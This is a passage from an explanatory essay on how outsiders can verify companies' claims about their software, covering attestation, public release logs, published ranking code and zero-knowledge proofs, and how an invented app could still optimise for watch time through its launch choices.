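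2. It makes the build reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the file the company runs. Outsiders compare the two by their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does.
3. A chip in each server computes the hash of the software as it starts, and signs the result with a key that nobody should be able to extract. This is hardware attestation.
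4. The company enters the hash of every release in a public log from which it can't delete anything unnoticed. The user's device refuses to send data to a server unless its signed hash is in the log.

If a company took only the first step, its servers could be running different software. Without the log, it could give one customer a version that nobody else would see.

Apple built Private Cloud Compute for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged software release can read it. Those servers have no general-purpose logging tool, and only metrics specified in advance can leave them. Restarting a server makes anything left in its storage unreadable. Apple says that even its administrators cannot see a user's data.

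Apple fully takes the third and fourth steps, but not the first two. It publishes the compiled software for every release but source code only for selected components, so researchers must infer what the rest does from its machine code. It also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish it. A version that recorded too much could therefore serve users for almost three months before outsiders could inspect it, although the log entry would remain as evidence.

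For these inspections, Apple provides tools that let researchers check that the log is consistent, start a release on a Mac, and modify it to see how it behaves, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple also pays rewards for finding vulnerabilities. The tools and rewards give outsiders a real chance of finding a broken promise, but they don't show users how thoroughly anyone has looked.

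Independent researchers have broken attestation on other manufacturers' chips. *TEE.fail* (2025), by a team that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, describes a device costing less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The team used it to extract keys from Intel's attestation system, which allowed them to forge its signatures. The attack requires physical access to the server, which offers more protection against remote hackers than against the company making the promise, since the company owns the building. Apple addresses this risk by photographing the components of each server before sealing it and having an outside observer monitor the checks when servers arrive.

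Attestation also covers only the servers that take part in it. The equipment that forwards requests to Apple's protected servers can't read the requests, but could presumably count them. Apple limits what such a count could reveal by sending requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address.

### What X's published code shows

X has taken only the first step. When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, it said outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users." The code reveals a good deal, including the stages a post passes through and the reactions the system tries to predict. But in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release "highly redacted, incomplete," though he saw no sign that the published parts were fake.

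Even authentic published code may differ from the code that runs. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines long, still contained code from 2023 that the current system no longer used. It included 36 references to parameters that a reader could have mistaken for live settings. The release also leaves out the prompts and weights of Grok, the language model that now helps label, filter and rank posts.

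The live settings can change between releases too. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the code again every four weeks. But platforms often adjust the weights in their formulas, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* X's servers don't send users a signed hash, so nobody outside can confirm that the published version produced a particular feed.

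Published code is therefore better for disproving a promise than for confirming one. If the live part of X's release used watch time as an input, that would be strong evidence against a promise not to use it, since X would have no obvious reason to invent that input. If watch time were absent, X might still be using it in one of the missing models.

### Proving how a feed was ranked

A company that won't publish its formula could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Lantern, the invented video app, wants to keep the weights W of its ranking model secret. It first publishes a commitment,

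c = Hash(W, r),

where r is a random number that stops anyone from guessing W. Lantern can't swap in different weights later, because they would not match c. When a viewer opens the app, Lantern scores candidate videos x₁, …, xₙ with a public function f and sends the feed with a proof of this statement:

There are W and r such that Hash(W, r) = c, and the videos are in descending order of f(W, xᵢ).

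To produce the proof, Lantern's software turns every addition and multiplication in the calculation into an equation. It combines the equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere if the arithmetic is right. The viewer's phone checks the polynomial at a random point. A polynomial of degree d that is not zero everywhere has at most d zeros, so if there are p points to choose from, a false calculation passes with probability at most d/p. If d is a billion and p is around 2²⁵⁵, that probability is less than one in 10⁶⁷.

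Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. In *zkGPT* (2025), Qu, Sun and colleagues needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. If each of Lantern's scores took as long to prove as a run of GPT-2, proving a feed chosen from 1,700 candidates would take almost 12 hours. A simpler ranking model would take much less time. Lantern could also commit to every feed it sends and then prove only the ones an auditor picks at random. If 1% of feeds broke the rule, 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

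The proof does not cover how Lantern produced the inputs. One input could be an "interest score" that another program calculates from minutes watched. The proof would still be valid because the ranking model never reads watch time itself, but editing the recorded minutes would change the feed. To rule this out, Lantern would also have to prove where each input came from, going back to the events that viewers' phones reported.

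### Proving how a model was trained

The same mathematics can cover training. A developer commits to the training data and the starting weights, then proves that each step followed the declared rule, such as

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η·g(Wₜ, Bₜ),

where Bₜ is a batch of the committed data, g is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is the size of the step. If the rule also specified exactly what each grader received, a proof could show that no written reasoning was included.

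Generating these proofs is still far too slow for large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. Checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds.

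*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes an approach that takes less computation. The developer gives an auditor the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor repeats parts of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. This could work for larger models, but the developer has to show the auditor its data. Chips also round numbers differently, so an honest rerun won't match exactly, and small changes could go undetected.

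### Choosing verified versions by watch time

Both attestation and these proofs show that a declared computation ran, but they can't rule out an undeclared one running elsewhere. For example, a proof can establish that some set of weights produced a given feed, but a promise never to use watch time covers every program the company runs, including a spreadsheet on a manager's laptop.

A company can prove that its ranking system does not take watch time as an input and still optimize the system for watch time. Suppose a company called Lantern publishes its ranking code, uses server attestation to show that this code is running, and supplies a proof with every feed, with the inputs traced to likes, shares and survey answers. Each week, its staff A/B test eight versions with slightly different weights and release the one with the most minutes watched.

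If each version's effect on minutes is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5%, the best of eight averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so each release adds about 0.7%. If the tests are accurate and the gains compound, after 26 weeks the average user watches for 49 minutes a day instead of 41. Every proof has been valid, but Lantern still optimizes for minutes through its launch decisions, because different test results would have led it to release different weights.

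An auditor could look for an undeclared training run at a large AI lab by accounting for all its chips' time, because such a run needs thousands of chips for weeks. This method would not work for Lantern, because its staff need only eight averages a week, which any phone could calculate.

Lantern could partly fix this by also making the choice of version a declared computation. Before each test, it would commit to all eight versions and to a decision rule that leaves out minutes, then prove that it chose the winner by that rule. If several versions passed, a public lottery could choose between them. But staff could still run a private test beforehand and enter only versions that had done well on minutes. To prevent this, Lantern would have to keep minutes data away from the people who design versions, perhaps on attested servers that release only a safety alarm. An inside audit would still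 have to check launch records and staff messages for other copies of the data.

The auditor could also test the launches statistically, using minutes that Lantern had recorded but kept sealed from its staff. If Lantern chose versions independently of minutes, the released version would have the most minutes about one week in eight, or roughly three times in 26 weeks. By chance, this would happen ten or more times in about one of every 1,400 such half-years. Versions that viewers find more satisfying may also keep them watching longer, so the auditor should compare versions with similar results on the declared metrics. Lantern could not offer this test if it had stopped measuring minutes.
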